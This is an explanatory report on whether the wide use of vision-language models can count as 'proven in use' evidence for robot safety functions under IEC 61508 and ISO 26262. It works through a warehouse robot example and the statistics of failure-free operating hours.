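# Can wide use of a vision-language model count as safety evidence in a robot? Proven in use, software qualification and safety elements out of context

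## Vision-language models in robots and the argument from wide use

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text that takes both as input and normally answers in text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped. More than a billion people know these models through chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, and companies run smaller ones to caption pictures and search video. Robot developers now also build control software on VLMs.

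Robots can hurt people, so their makers must show that the control software is safe enough. This is hard and expensive for a neural network. Safety engineering has an old shortcut for components that have been in use for a long time. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, a maker can claim that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its operating record shows it is reliable enough for a stated safety use. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has its own version of this claim. It also has rules for qualifying existing software and for "safety elements out of context", which are components that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will use them.

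The idea of applying the proven-in-use argument to machine learning predates current VLMs. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, compared five ways of fitting learned components into the standards, including proven in use. They considered it the cheapest and easiest, but nobody may retrain the network afterwards. The proposal looks more attractive now than it did in 2020 because few software components have had as many users as VLMs.

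### Two ways to put a VLM in a robot

A vision-language model (VLM) usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, the numerical units a language model works on. A projector converts those tokens into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question and generates an answer. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, a small VLM intended for robots, describes this design. Training sets the network's weights, about 2.4 billion numbers in this model. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can give different answers about the same picture, so for safety purposes they are different components.

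The simpler way to use a VLM in a robot is to leave its weights unchanged. Other software on the robot sends the model camera images and a question, the model replies in words, and ordinary code or a second network acts on the reply. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 works this way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans multi-step tasks and hands the movements to a separate action model. ER 2's predecessor could read pressure gauges, a skill Google developed with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to The Decoder.

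A robot builder who calls ER 2 through Google's public interface uses it unmodified, but that does not show that ER 2 is the model behind the Gemini app. The first generation started from Gemini 2.0, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER are two new Gemini models*, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later version as "based on Gemini". Google does not name ER 2's starting weights in its announcements of the model.

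*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated manipulation tasks, with its weights fixed and no robot training. Astra chose every motion target, and geometry software turned the targets into joint commands. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, although those policies had not received the written task descriptions that Astra got. Its success rate varied widely between tasks. It was 60% on one pushing task and zero on a tube-insertion task where the best trained policy reached 59.3%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a second group, also found that Astra's success depended heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues also ran hardware tests, in which unsafe actions damaged equipment.

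The other way is to use the VLM as a backbone, a pretrained model on which developers build a robot policy. The policy is the learned program that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers take the VLM's weights, add a part that outputs movements, and train the combination on recordings of robots at work. The result is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models widely use pretrained VLMs as backbones.

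One recent example is *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence. Its backbone started as Gemma3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. An added "action expert" of 860 million parameters takes the backbone's internal activity as input and produces a short run of joint or gripper commands. Training changes the backbone by teaching it to predict coded robot actions.

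NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a policy for humanoid robots, is further removed from any chat model. NVIDIA (2026) built it on Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which it had made by further training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) records that the previous version, N1.6, had a different backbone, called Eagle. NVIDIA tells users that moving from N1.6 to N1.7 is "a drop-in swap", and existing configurations do keep working. But the new backbone has a different history from the old one, which matters to a safety engineer even though the policy's name has barely changed.

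A VLM can also monitor a robot's surroundings while other software carries out the task. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Grid Robotics proposes a fast monitor that watches for events that cannot wait for the planner, such as a person entering the workspace, and may stop the robot under fixed rules. The monitor can be a small VLM, a set of rule-based detectors, or both. Google promotes ER 2 for a similar role. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. Their announcement reports gains on benchmarks, but not the failure rate that a safety standard would require.

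### Functional safety, and the standards that apply to robots

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. Its basic unit is the safety function, which must work to keep a specified hazard acceptably unlikely. An example is stopping when a person is near. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and severe each one is, choose measures against it, and write requirements for those measures. Then they design the system, check it against the requirements, and monitor it in service.

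The standards separate two kinds of failure. A random failure comes from hardware that breaks or wears out at an unpredictable time, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. If a manufacturer has a million such relays in use, the number that fail in a year gives a decent estimate of the next relay's failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design or training, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. The National Academies report gives the example of an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Every copy of that classifier has the same fault, and running a thousand copies for a year in a country without snow would give little sign of it.

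A VLM's weights do not wear out, so the failures that matter here are systematic ones. (Some models pick their words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently twice. That is still a property of the trained model, and has nothing to do with ageing hardware.)

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act often or continuously, each level limits the average frequency of dangerous failures, meaning those that stop the function from doing its job or cause the hazard. At SIL 2 the limit is one per million hours. Higher levels also require stricter development methods, because a numerical limit does little by itself to prevent design faults. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, which engineers derive from how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well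 a driver or bystander could control it. No official table converts one scale into the other.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the installation around it. Other standards can apply if the robot has a mobile base, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks. Robot makers use one of two machinery standards for the reliability of the control system. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e, and level d allows the same range of hourly failure rates as SIL 2. IEC 62061 uses SILs directly.

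IEC 62061 is the machinery standard within the framework of IEC 61508, and its scope excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems (IEC, 2026). A computer running a VLM, a neural network with billions of weights, looks like such a subsystem. So if the VLM is to carry a safety function, IEC 62061 is not enough for the integrator, the company that builds a component into a system and answers for that system's safety. The integrator has to go back to IEC 61508, where proven in use is one of three routes for software.

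ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, so a builder of warehouse robots can apply it only by analogy. Doing so can be worthwhile, since the car industry has thought hard about reusing software, but following ISO 26262 does not make a robot conform to the robot standards.

### A warehouse robot

One example will serve throughout. All of its numbers are assumed, chosen to be plausible and easy to calculate with.

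A mobile robot with an arm fetches boxes in a warehouse where people also work. It drives at 1.5 metres per second. Once a second, it sends a VLM a camera picture and a prompt asking whether a person is in the robot's path. If the VLM answers "yes", the robot stops. The integrator's risk assessment requires SIL 2 for this function, and the robot has no other way to detect people.

That last assumption is unfavorable to the robot, but the question of credit arises only where the VLM itself has to be right. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that if an independent monitor checks a learned component, the monitor takes over the safety requirement and the learned component no longer has to meet it. An integrator who fits a certified laser scanner would therefore not need credit for the VLM.

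The robot asks 3,600 questions an hour. Suppose that in one out of a hundred of them a person really is in the path. A wrong "yes" in an empty aisle costs a little time and harms nobody, so a dangerous failure can happen only in the other 36. Those 36 are the demands, the occasions on which the component must give a correct result. Morikawa and Matsubara, drawing on a technical specification for safety-related sensors, give a formula that connects an hourly limit to a limit per demand:

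P > 1 − L/D

Here P is the probability of a safe result on a single demand, L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. If L is one failure per million hours and D is 36, the model may miss a person at most once in about 36 million demands. A single robot running day and night would take a million hours, or 114 years, to reach that many demands.

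The example treats every miss as a dangerous failure. This is strict, because the robot queries the model again a second later, after travelling a metre and a half. But the next image will look much like the last one, so a model that has missed a person crouching behind a pallet may well miss them again.

The example is realistic. In its sample code for Cosmos-Reason2-2B, NVIDIA gives the model a video and the prompt "Is it safe to turn right?" In the same documentation, NVIDIA warns that the model may not follow its input accurately in difficult scenes, such as those with low light and heavy motion blur or with several people doing different things at once. Both conditions could occur in a warehouse during a night shift.

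### The argument in six steps

Nobody is going to run one robot for 114 years, and this is where the model's history outside robotics becomes tempting. The argument for giving credit goes like this:

1. People have used the model on a very large scale.
2. What they used is the same element as the one in the robot.
3. The conditions of use were sufficiently alike.
4. Somebody would have noticed and recorded dangerous failures.
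5. Those failures were rare enough.
6. So the model is reliable enough in the robot.

The first five lines must all hold. If the fourth does not, for example, a clean record may only mean that nobody was looking for failures, and the fifth cannot be checked.

The second premise is hard to defend when the VLM serves as a backbone, because π0.7's developers trained theirs further and NVIDIA had already altered Qwen's weights before GR00T training began. A defender of the argument could reply that most of a policy's knowledge comes from the pretrained model. In support of this, Lin and colleagues found that the original pretrained representation was a key source of the policy's performance, and that updating the weights with a light method gave a more reliable starting point than retraining all of them.

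A robot policy can inherit a VLM's skill without inheriting its reliability. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared policies built on different VLMs. Policies that started from a VLM consistently beat those trained from scratch, but a VLM's general abilities poorly predicted how well the resulting policy did its tasks. The paper also found that further training of the vision encoder was essential for good control, while the language part mattered less. So developers most need to change the vision encoder, which the warehouse robot depends on to notice a person. The second premise is most likely to hold when an integrator puts the same model that people have been using into the robot, with its weights unchanged.

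### How large the use is

The first premise is the easiest to support. OpenAI said at a briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly active users, more than 100 million of them paying, as Eastmoney reported in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). That was up from 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News. Fortune (2025) reported 650 million monthly users for Google's Gemini app, up from 450 million in July of that year. The Gemini figure is now a year old, and it includes anyone who used the app even once in a month, so it is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure.

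If only 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users sent one picture with a person in it, the model would process 36 million such pictures in a week. The warehouse robot would need 114 years to reach the same count, so it is understandable that someone would want to use the model's wide use as safety evidence.

A user count is not a count of demands, however. It includes people who only type. It also counts users of a product, and the company hosting that product can change the model without changing the product's name. Successive models from one company can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same robot interface as GPT-6 Astra, and it succeeded in 0.88% of trials, about a twenty-fifth of Astra's rate. An assessor would have to divide ChatGPT's usage record by model version before attributing any of it to a particular set of weights.

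A large hosted model can be slow, and it needs a network connection. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second walking test took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, nearly three hours in total, with the simulated world paused while the model worked. That task was much harder than spotting a person, and Hansen and Xu describe ER 2 as answering in under a second. But Parada notes that many robots have to work without network delay or an internet connection, and Google sells a separate on-device action model for them. The warehouse robot has a deadline every second and patchy Wi-Fi between steel racks, so it would more plausibly carry an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run) with a few billion parameters.

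The developer of such a model publishes the files, other people run copies on their own machines, and the developer does not ordinarily learn what happens there. The public record is a download count, which does not measure operating experience. One download may supply five hundred robots for a year, or a student who deletes the file the next day, and automated test systems may download the same weights repeatedly. To work out operating experience from downloads, someone would have to know how many copies ran, for how many hours, how many pictures they processed per hour, and which of them ran the original weights rather than a retrained version. The first premise is therefore strongest for large hosted models, but the robot is more likely to carry a small one, whose hours of use nobody has added up.

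## What proven in use requires

"Proven in use" has a narrower meaning in Part 4 of IEC 61508 than in everyday speech, where it can describe any product that has worked well for years. The claimant must analyse the operating experience of one specific configuration of an element, such as a sensor or a program. The analysis must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the element to reach its SIL.

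This definition excludes some of the evidence that people might offer for a VLM. A good record for ChatGPT as a product, or for Alibaba's Qwen models as a family, does not count because it does not belong to a specific configuration. The claim is also about faults in design or training, so a large number of hours of use is not enough unless someone has examined the failures and judged whether such faults caused them.

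The certification company exida, in its glossary entry *Proven in use*, lists operating hours, revision history, fault reporting systems and field failure data as the necessary evidence. The *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) of the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with the standard, has a longer list of minimum requirements. The Association expects the user to have a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. A warehouse robot's user would have to record a missed person separately from a needless stop in an empty aisle. The user also needs evidence that the earlier application is "clearly comparable", records of firmware revisions, and evidence about the manufacturer's quality and configuration management. The Association calls these requirements very demanding and warns users to study the clauses closely before choosing this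 solution.

EEMUA's *Prior use*, an entry on the process industries' closely related term for proven in use, explains that enough verifiable experience from very similar applications removes the need to follow IEC 61508's techniques for avoiding systematic faults. This exemption would be very valuable for a VLM, because many of those techniques assume a program that an engineer designed in modules and can read line by line, so they fit a trained network badly. A support article on proven in use from the automation company Omron (2025) lists what the integrator must still do: respect the limits on hardware architecture, calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, and specify what the system does when it detects a fault. The warehouse integrator would therefore still have to calculate how often the robot's computer will break down, even if the VLM had a perfect record.

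### Three routes for existing software

Clause 7.4.2.12 of IEC 61508-3:2010, the software part of the standard, sets out three routes for an integrator to build a safety function from existing software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2015) explains these routes for assessors.

Route 1S is for software whose developer followed IEC 61508 from the start, at the required SIL. No one has announced such a VLM on the market, and an integrator cannot redo the development of a finished one. The design rules would also be hard to meet. Assessors look for a modular design whose functions they can identify, isolate and test. If one program performs both safety functions and other functions, they treat all of it as safety-related unless the design shows adequate independence between them. In a VLM, the weights that help to recognise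 a person also help to read a menu, so assessors would treat all 2.4 billion weights as safety-related.

Route 3S is for software whose developer did not follow the standard. An assessor later examines how the developer made it. For a VLM, the assessor would need to see the training data, the tests and the record of changes. A company that publishes a model's weights usually publishes only a summary of these, and an integrator has little power to demand more.

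Route 2S is the proven-in-use route. It is attractive for a VLM because operating history takes the place of evidence about the model's development, so the integrator needs to know less about how the model was developed. Whichever route they choose, the integrator must still supply a safety manual. The manual specifies the element's configuration, describes the hardware and software around it, and states the assumptions that justify its use.

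The standard's text for Route 2S contains no conditions for software. It refers the reader to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which deals with complete systems including their hardware, even though Part 2 excludes software from its scope. The Association therefore tells assessors in its guide to judge the software as if it were a hardware element. This can lead to serious errors, because all copies of a program share the same faults, and another copy adds information only if it receives inputs that the others have not.

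In July 2013 the safety researcher Peter Ladkin told a mailing list that the German national committee was working on new proven-in-use conditions for software. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) quotes his message, which refers to a worked example of the trouble that the lax conditions of 2010 could cause. Loebl had met the argument from past use between 2008 and 2010, when he reviewed a proposal to put existing software into new American power reactors. The proposal's backers pointed out that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

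IEC published a fix three years after Ladkin's message. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a short technical specification numbered TS 61508-3-1, gives explicit conditions for software and was meant to replace the Route 2S text in a later edition. It covers only claims for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the warehouse robot, at SIL 2, is just within its scope.

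### The conditions of IEC TS 61508-3-1

A contributor to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, another thread on the same mailing list, described proven in use as an argument by analogy. The argument is that a program worked in one situation, a second situation is like the first, and so the program will work there too. The contributor considered such arguments inherently weak because the conclusion depends on choosing the right meaning of "like". Most of the conditions in the technical specification can be read as attempts to define that word.

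The table applies these conditions to the most favourable version of the warehouse robot, which runs an open-weight VLM with unchanged weights. "Achievable" means that nobody has met the condition in advance, but the integrator could do the work to meet it.

| Condition | Status for the warehouse VLM |
|---|---|
| 4.2 a) A description of the element exists and is available | Met |
| 4.2 a) The description fulfils the standard's clause on software safety requirements | Unmet, perhaps achievable |
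| 4.2 a) The description covers the previous use | Unmet |
| 4.2 b) Records document execution with every claimed combination of inputs, sequences and timing that will occur in the robot | Unmet |
| 4.2 c) Combinations outside the claim comply with a separate clause, 4.8 | Unclear |
| 4.2 d) The claimed combinations occurred with the same relative frequency in the past use | Unmet |
| 4.2 e) Evidence shows that the documentation is complete | Unmet |
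| 4.2 f) Documented analysis and tests cover the element together with its hardware | Achievable |
| 4.3 a) The hardware is identical | Unmet |
| 4.3 a) The demand profile is identical | Unmet |

Developers of open-weight models normally publish a description of the model, as NVIDIA does for Cosmos-Reason2-2B. But such a description does not guarantee that the model will detect a person at a stated distance, within a stated time, in stated lighting. The integrator may be able to provide this missing information, because IEC accepts documents that come with the safety function instead of with the existing software.

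The written requirement also limits which past use counts as evidence. IEC defines a reused software function at the level of the requirements specification, so the function here is "report whether a person is in the robot's path". Someone who used the model on a photo of a fuse box used the same weights for a different function. Captioning holiday pictures also requires the model to recognise people, so some of the record is arguably relevant, but someone would have to sort it to find out how much.

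The requirement about combinations of inputs is the hardest to meet. A small colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains 7,372,800 bits, so there are 2^7,372,800 possible pictures, a number with more than two million digits. Most of these are noise, but there are still far too many realistic warehouse scenes to list. For large input ranges, IEC suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into classes. This works well for a program that opens a valve above 80 degrees. An engineer can read the code and show that it treats every temperature from 81 to 200 the same way, so a few recorded values can stand for all of them.

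Reading a VLM's code does not help to divide its pictures into classes. A typical model performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture of a given size, so by that method they all fall into a single class. The integrator would have to divide them by content, for example by lighting, distance, posture and how much of the person a pallet hides. Such classes are useful for planning tests, but the model may not treat all members of a class alike. The developers of the classifier for bears and dogs could have defined a class called "dogs outdoors" and still missed the role of the snow. IEC also warns that a proven-in-use demonstration can be difficult when the inputs are analogue data. The VLM receives the camera's pictures in digital form, but what they record varies continuously with light and angle.

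Sequences and timing are easier. The robot can send every query with the same prompt and no earlier conversation in the model's memory. If the answer is one word and the computer does nothing else, the integrator can measure the shortest and longest response times and set limits. IEC notes that such timing relations are the most common and that practical methods exist for verifying them. The only difficulty is that the records must also show the model running this way in the past, and a chat user may send a picture in the middle of a long conversation.

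An integrator might limit the claim, for instance to well-lit aisles with people standing upright. Images outside the claim then come under clause 4.8. But the robot would need a second detector to identify those images, which is itself a difficult recognition task.

The record would also have to include each kind of scene about as often as the robot will encounter it in the warehouse, because a failure rate is an average over the inputs the model happened to receive. And the record would have to be demonstrably complete. A company that hosts a model could in principle search its logs, subject to its privacy promises, but there are no central logs for a model that people run on their own machines.

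The tests under 4.2 f) are the part that the integrator controls. The integrator states the goal of each test run, describes the tests, estimates how much confidence they give, and shows that this is enough for the goal. The tests also cover accuracy, response time, and behaviour under overload and after a fault. A robot builder should do this work anyway, but it would produce new evidence about the model in the robot, and the argument from wide use was meant to reduce the effort of producing such evidence.

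The requirement for identical hardware can matter even for a neural network. IEC names the processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour. Chat companies run their models on large accelerators in data centres, while a mobile robot carries a small battery-powered computer. Two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change a borderline answer from "yes" to "no". Builders also often store the weights less precisely to save memory. For a model with 2.4 billion weights, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the space from about 4.8 gigabytes to 1.2 but changes nearly every weight.

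Read literally, these conditions would arguably exclude most ordinary software too, because few programs have records of every combination of inputs and manufacturers often replace processors. The 61508 Association's phrase "clearly comparable" suggests a milder practice than "identical", and a reasonable assessor might accept a new processor after comparing its outputs with those of the old one on a large set of pictures. But for a widely used VLM, there is still no record of which scenes the model has processed or how often.

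### The conditions of ISO 26262-8, clause 14

When the first edition of ISO 26262 arrived, car makers already had components with years of service but no development documents in the new style. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), sets out the proven-in-use argument in Part 8, clause 14. The requirements come under four headings: the credit, the minimum information on the candidate, the analysis of modifications to the candidate, and the analysis of field data.

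The credit is the share of the normal safety work that the argument replaces, and the candidate is the component that should receive it. In ISO's vocabulary, a candidate's definition and conditions of use must be identical to those of something already in operation, or have a very high degree of commonality with them. This is a little looser than IEC's requirement that hardware and demand profiles be identical. ISO also expects candidates to change, so it has a separate analysis of modifications, in which the engineer must show that differences between the old and new versions do not undermine the claim.

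For an open-weight VLM, identifying the candidate is easy. The integrator can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the files, which anyone can later use to confirm that a copy has the same weights. Commonality of use is doubtful, because the model would have been used on phones or in data centres and would now run on a moving machine. The requirement on modifications is met if the model hasn't been changed, but the field data are the weakest part of the case.

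Schlummer's German dissertation, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise* (2012), illustrates what serious field data look like. It criticises the standard's proven-in-use rules as they stood before the 2018 edition and develops an alternative based on a component's real behaviour in the field. To test the method on an actual component, Schlummer worked out separate mileage distributions for 49 variants of one range of cars, which differed in body shape, engine, four-wheel drive and other features. He did this because an event count means little without the distance driven, and a diesel estate may cover a different distance in a year from a petrol saloon. The equivalent for a VLM would be the number of pictures with people in them that the model had processed for each kind of user, which a download count does not provide.

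ISO 26262 also limits its scope to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and does not address a system's nominal performance. If the VLM misses a person crouching behind a pallet because its training included few such pictures, one can argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the computer ran correctly and the weights are exactly as the developer released them. The model is then just not good enough, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards from insufficient performance. An integrator who borrows clause 14 for a warehouse robot would therefore need to explain why a training gap counts as a failure the clause covers.

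### Is it the same element?

All of these conditions apply only if the model in the robot is the same one that has the history of use, which was the second step of the argument from wide use. Whether it is the same depends on how the robot uses the VLM, and three cases cover most designs.

The case for counting earlier use is strongest when the robot queries an unmodified model in words, but identical weights are not enough. The answer also depends on the software that resizes the picture, the prompt, the rule for choosing each output word, and the program that carries out the arithmetic. A chat product adds hidden instructions and may filter the answers. If the product shrinks pictures to one size and the robot to another, a distant person may cover twenty pixels in one and five in the other. When existing software comes with a certificate, the 61508 Association tells assessors to check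 that its configuration and release number match those of the software proposed for the safety function. The same check is reasonable when the evidence is a record of past use. An integrator can pass it by copying the complete setup from an earlier deployment, but then only deployments that used that setup count as evidence.

The provider of a hosted model can change it under the same name, so a robot that passed its assessment in March could be running a different model in April. The robot builder has no file to checksum and cannot verify that the model is unchanged. Some providers offer versions with a fixed date in the name, which helps, but the builder must still trust the provider not to change that version and must start again when the provider withdraws it.

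In the second case, developers keep the VLM's weights frozen and train a new part that takes its internal activations as input. These are the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. The new part turns them into movements or a stop signal. The frozen weights have the same checksum as before, so by that measure the VLM is the same element. A developer could argue that a model that reliably describes pictures must represent their content internally, and that the new part merely uses that representation.

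Users have only seen the model's words. Their experience covers the whole path from picture to answer, including later layers that may correct or fill in what is missing earlier. It does not show whether the activations at layer 20 distinguish a crouching person from a sack. Similarly, if a thermometer's display has been right for years and an engineer then solders a wire to the sensor inside to read the voltage directly, the sensor may be excellent, but the record covers the display, and the new part has no record. In the terms of the technical specification, the reused function has changed from answering a question to supplying a signal, a function with no previous use. A frozen backbone can therefore fail the condition even though its file is unchanged.

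The third case is a fine-tuned backbone, as in π0.7. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the backbone becomes a different element. An integrator could only support a proven-in-use claim for it by arguing from the old version to the new one. The Association's guide describes how to do this for ordinary software. An integrator can claim proven in use for an earlier release with a full operating history and satisfactory defect records, use that release as a baseline, justify the changes since then under Route 3S, and follow Route 1S from then on.

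This works for conventional programs because an engineer can list the changed lines and show which functions they cannot affect. Fine-tuning, however, may slightly alter every weight in a model. Some lighter methods keep the original weights and add a small set of new ones, but the new weights are used to compute every answer, so they can affect any function.

A developer could instead measure how much the behaviour changed, by running both versions on the same pictures of people and counting how often the new one misses somebody whom the old one noticed. If the old version misses at most a fraction m of people, and the new one misses a further fraction d, the new version misses at most m + d. A computer can find these disagreements without anybody labelling each picture. However, the warehouse robot needs a miss rate of no more than about one in 36 million. To keep the credit, the developer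 has to show that d is of that order too, which takes tens of millions of varied pictures of people in conditions like those in the warehouse. An integrator who had those pictures could test the new model directly, but would also have to make sure that each one really contains a person. The comparison also requires a model that still answers the old question in words, so it can't be made with a policy that has learned to output joint commands instead.

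### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is replacing the 2010 edition. Voting on the new Part 7, the overview of techniques and measures, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on the new Part 3. As of early December, the project entries list both parts as still in development, without the voting results. The 2010 text and the 2016 technical specification therefore remain the ones to use.

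The new Part 3 absorbs the technical specification, moving its requirements into Clause 7 and adding requirements for systematic capability levels SC 3 and SC 4 (IEC, 2026). Systematic capability grades, from 1 to 4, the confidence that an element's systematic faults are under control at the SIL with the same number. If the text passes in this form, the main standard will give Route 2S its own conditions for software, and the SIL 2 ceiling will be removed. This does not make a claim for a VLM easier, because a builder who cannot document the model's inputs for SIL 2 is not helped by being allowed to claim SIL 3. The scope section of the new Part 1 also clarifies the position of artificial intelligence.

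Annex D of Part 7, which covers proven in use, has new wording, explanations and examples. In a February 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the annex is titled "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". It is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The draft's table of contents lists sections on when operating history is an effective guide to future use and on difficulties with statistical models of software, plus a short section on the Route 2S claim itself. It also lists two tables of the failure-free operation a claimant needs, one in demands and the other in hours.

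## How much failure-free use each integrity level needs

A long record without failures suggests a low failure rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. The length of record needed depends on the failure rate the claimant wants to demonstrate and how confident they want to be. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both rely on a short calculation of this length.

### The rule for a clean record

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is then

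e^(−λT)

Take a component exactly at the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. It has a 37% chance of getting through its first million hours without one, so a clean million hours is weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 3 million hours is only 5%. If the record is still clean at that point, either the true rate is below the limit or something has happened that would happen at most one time in twenty. Engineers call this 95% confidence. For a confidence C and a target rate λ₀, the number of hours needed is

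T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀

The numerator of this fraction is about 3.0 for 95% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 1.2 for 70%. The same values apply when counting failure-free demands, if the target is a small probability of failure per demand.

The rule requires a very large amount of failure-free use when the target is strict. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies it to automated cars, with factors from 2.99 to 9.21 (for 99.99% confidence). The paper estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident in 250 million kilometres, and sets a target for the automated car that is 20 to 1,000 times stricter. The car would then have to drive between 15 billion and 2.3 trillion kilometres without a fatal accident.

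If the record contains f dangerous failures, the formula becomes

T = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / (2λ₀)

Here χ²(C; 2f + 2) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom falls with probability C. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. With no failures and 95% confidence it is 5.99, and half of that is the factor of 3.0 in the simple rule. One failure raises the factor to 4.7, two raise it to 6.3, and ten raise it to 17.

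So a failure lengthens the required record but doesn't rule out the claim. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* reports that some engineers disagree and think the maker should fix the cause of any systematic failure and start counting again from zero. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, explain that the restart is necessary because someone who has found and fixed ten faults in 10,000 hours should expect to find more in the next 10,000. The maker of a VLM would have to either retrain it, which produces a different element with no operating hours, or ask an assessor to accept a known way of missing a person.

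### What the two standards require

IEC (2000) tabulates the rule in Annex D of Part 7. The table below gives its figures for functions that act often or continuously. The last column is recalculated from the highest failure rate that each SIL allows.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours in Annex D, 95% | Clean hours in Annex D, 99% | Clean hours at the upper end of the range, 95% |
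|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 million |

The 2010 edition has the same figures. In the copy that Daniels and Tudor print, the 99% entry for SIL 1 is 460,000 hours, but the formula and the 2000 edition both give 4.6 million hours.

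Annex D divides by the lower end of each range, so a claimant for SIL 2 must demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the function may fail ten times as often. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) divides by the upper end, which gives a tenth of the hours. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) also uses the upper end and gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1. Analog Devices suggests a reason for using the lower end: the component is only one part of the safety function, so it should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. This makes sense for the warehouse robot, because its camera, computer and brakes can fail too.

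The choice can determine whether the evidence is sufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants SIL 3. That is more than twice what Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for 99% confidence, but a third of what Annex D requires for 95%.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, mistakenly says that 300,000 failure-free hours give 90% confidence in SIL 1 and 460,000 give 95%. The correct confidence levels are 95% and 99%, and 90% needs only 230,000 hours. In the essay's example, a sensor maker has half a million failure-free hours. By the correct formula, that gives over 99% confidence that the sensor meets the SIL 1 limit, but only 39% that it meets the SIL 2 limit.

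The second slip concerns functions that act less than once a year, for which Annex D counts demands instead of hours. Analog Devices divides the SIL 2 figure of 30 million hours by 10,000 hours a year and gets 30,000 demands. The correct result is 3,000, which matches the SIL 2 figure in Annex D. The annex gives 30,000 demands for SIL 3.

ISO 26262 uses the same formula with 70% confidence. Schlummer took the limits below from the text of the standard shortly before its first publication.

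| Level | Limit on incidents per hour | Clean hours at 70% confidence | Clean hours the same limit would need at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30 million |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300 million |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300 million |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |

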